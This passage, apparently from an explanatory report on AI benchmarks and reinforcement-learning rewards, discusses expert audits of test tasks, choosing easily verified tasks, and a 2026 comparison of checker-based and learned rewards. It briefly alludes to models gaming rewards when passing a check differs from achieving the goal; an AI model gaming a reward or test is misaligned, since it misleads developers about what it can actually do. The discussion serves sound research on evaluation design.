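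Expert audits can find faults that no program was written to detect, such as a test that requires an unstated function name. They take a lot of labor (OpenAI's audit used at least six engineers for each of 138 tasks) and assume that the experts can recognize a correct solution. This assumption starts to fail on the hardest material, as it did for some questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

Developers can also avoid much of the problem by choosing tasks like the Jacobian conjecture, where a solution is hard to find but quick to verify. *What Broke & Why* recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, and says such rewards are hard to game when passing the check is the same as achieving the goal. However, this narrows the range of training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on checkable and open-ended tasks, and found that training on chat prompts with a learned reward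 model improved mathematics and code almost as much as RLVR on math did. But when the reward came from an automatic checker, improvement on open-ended tasks leveled off, whatever prompts the model trained on.
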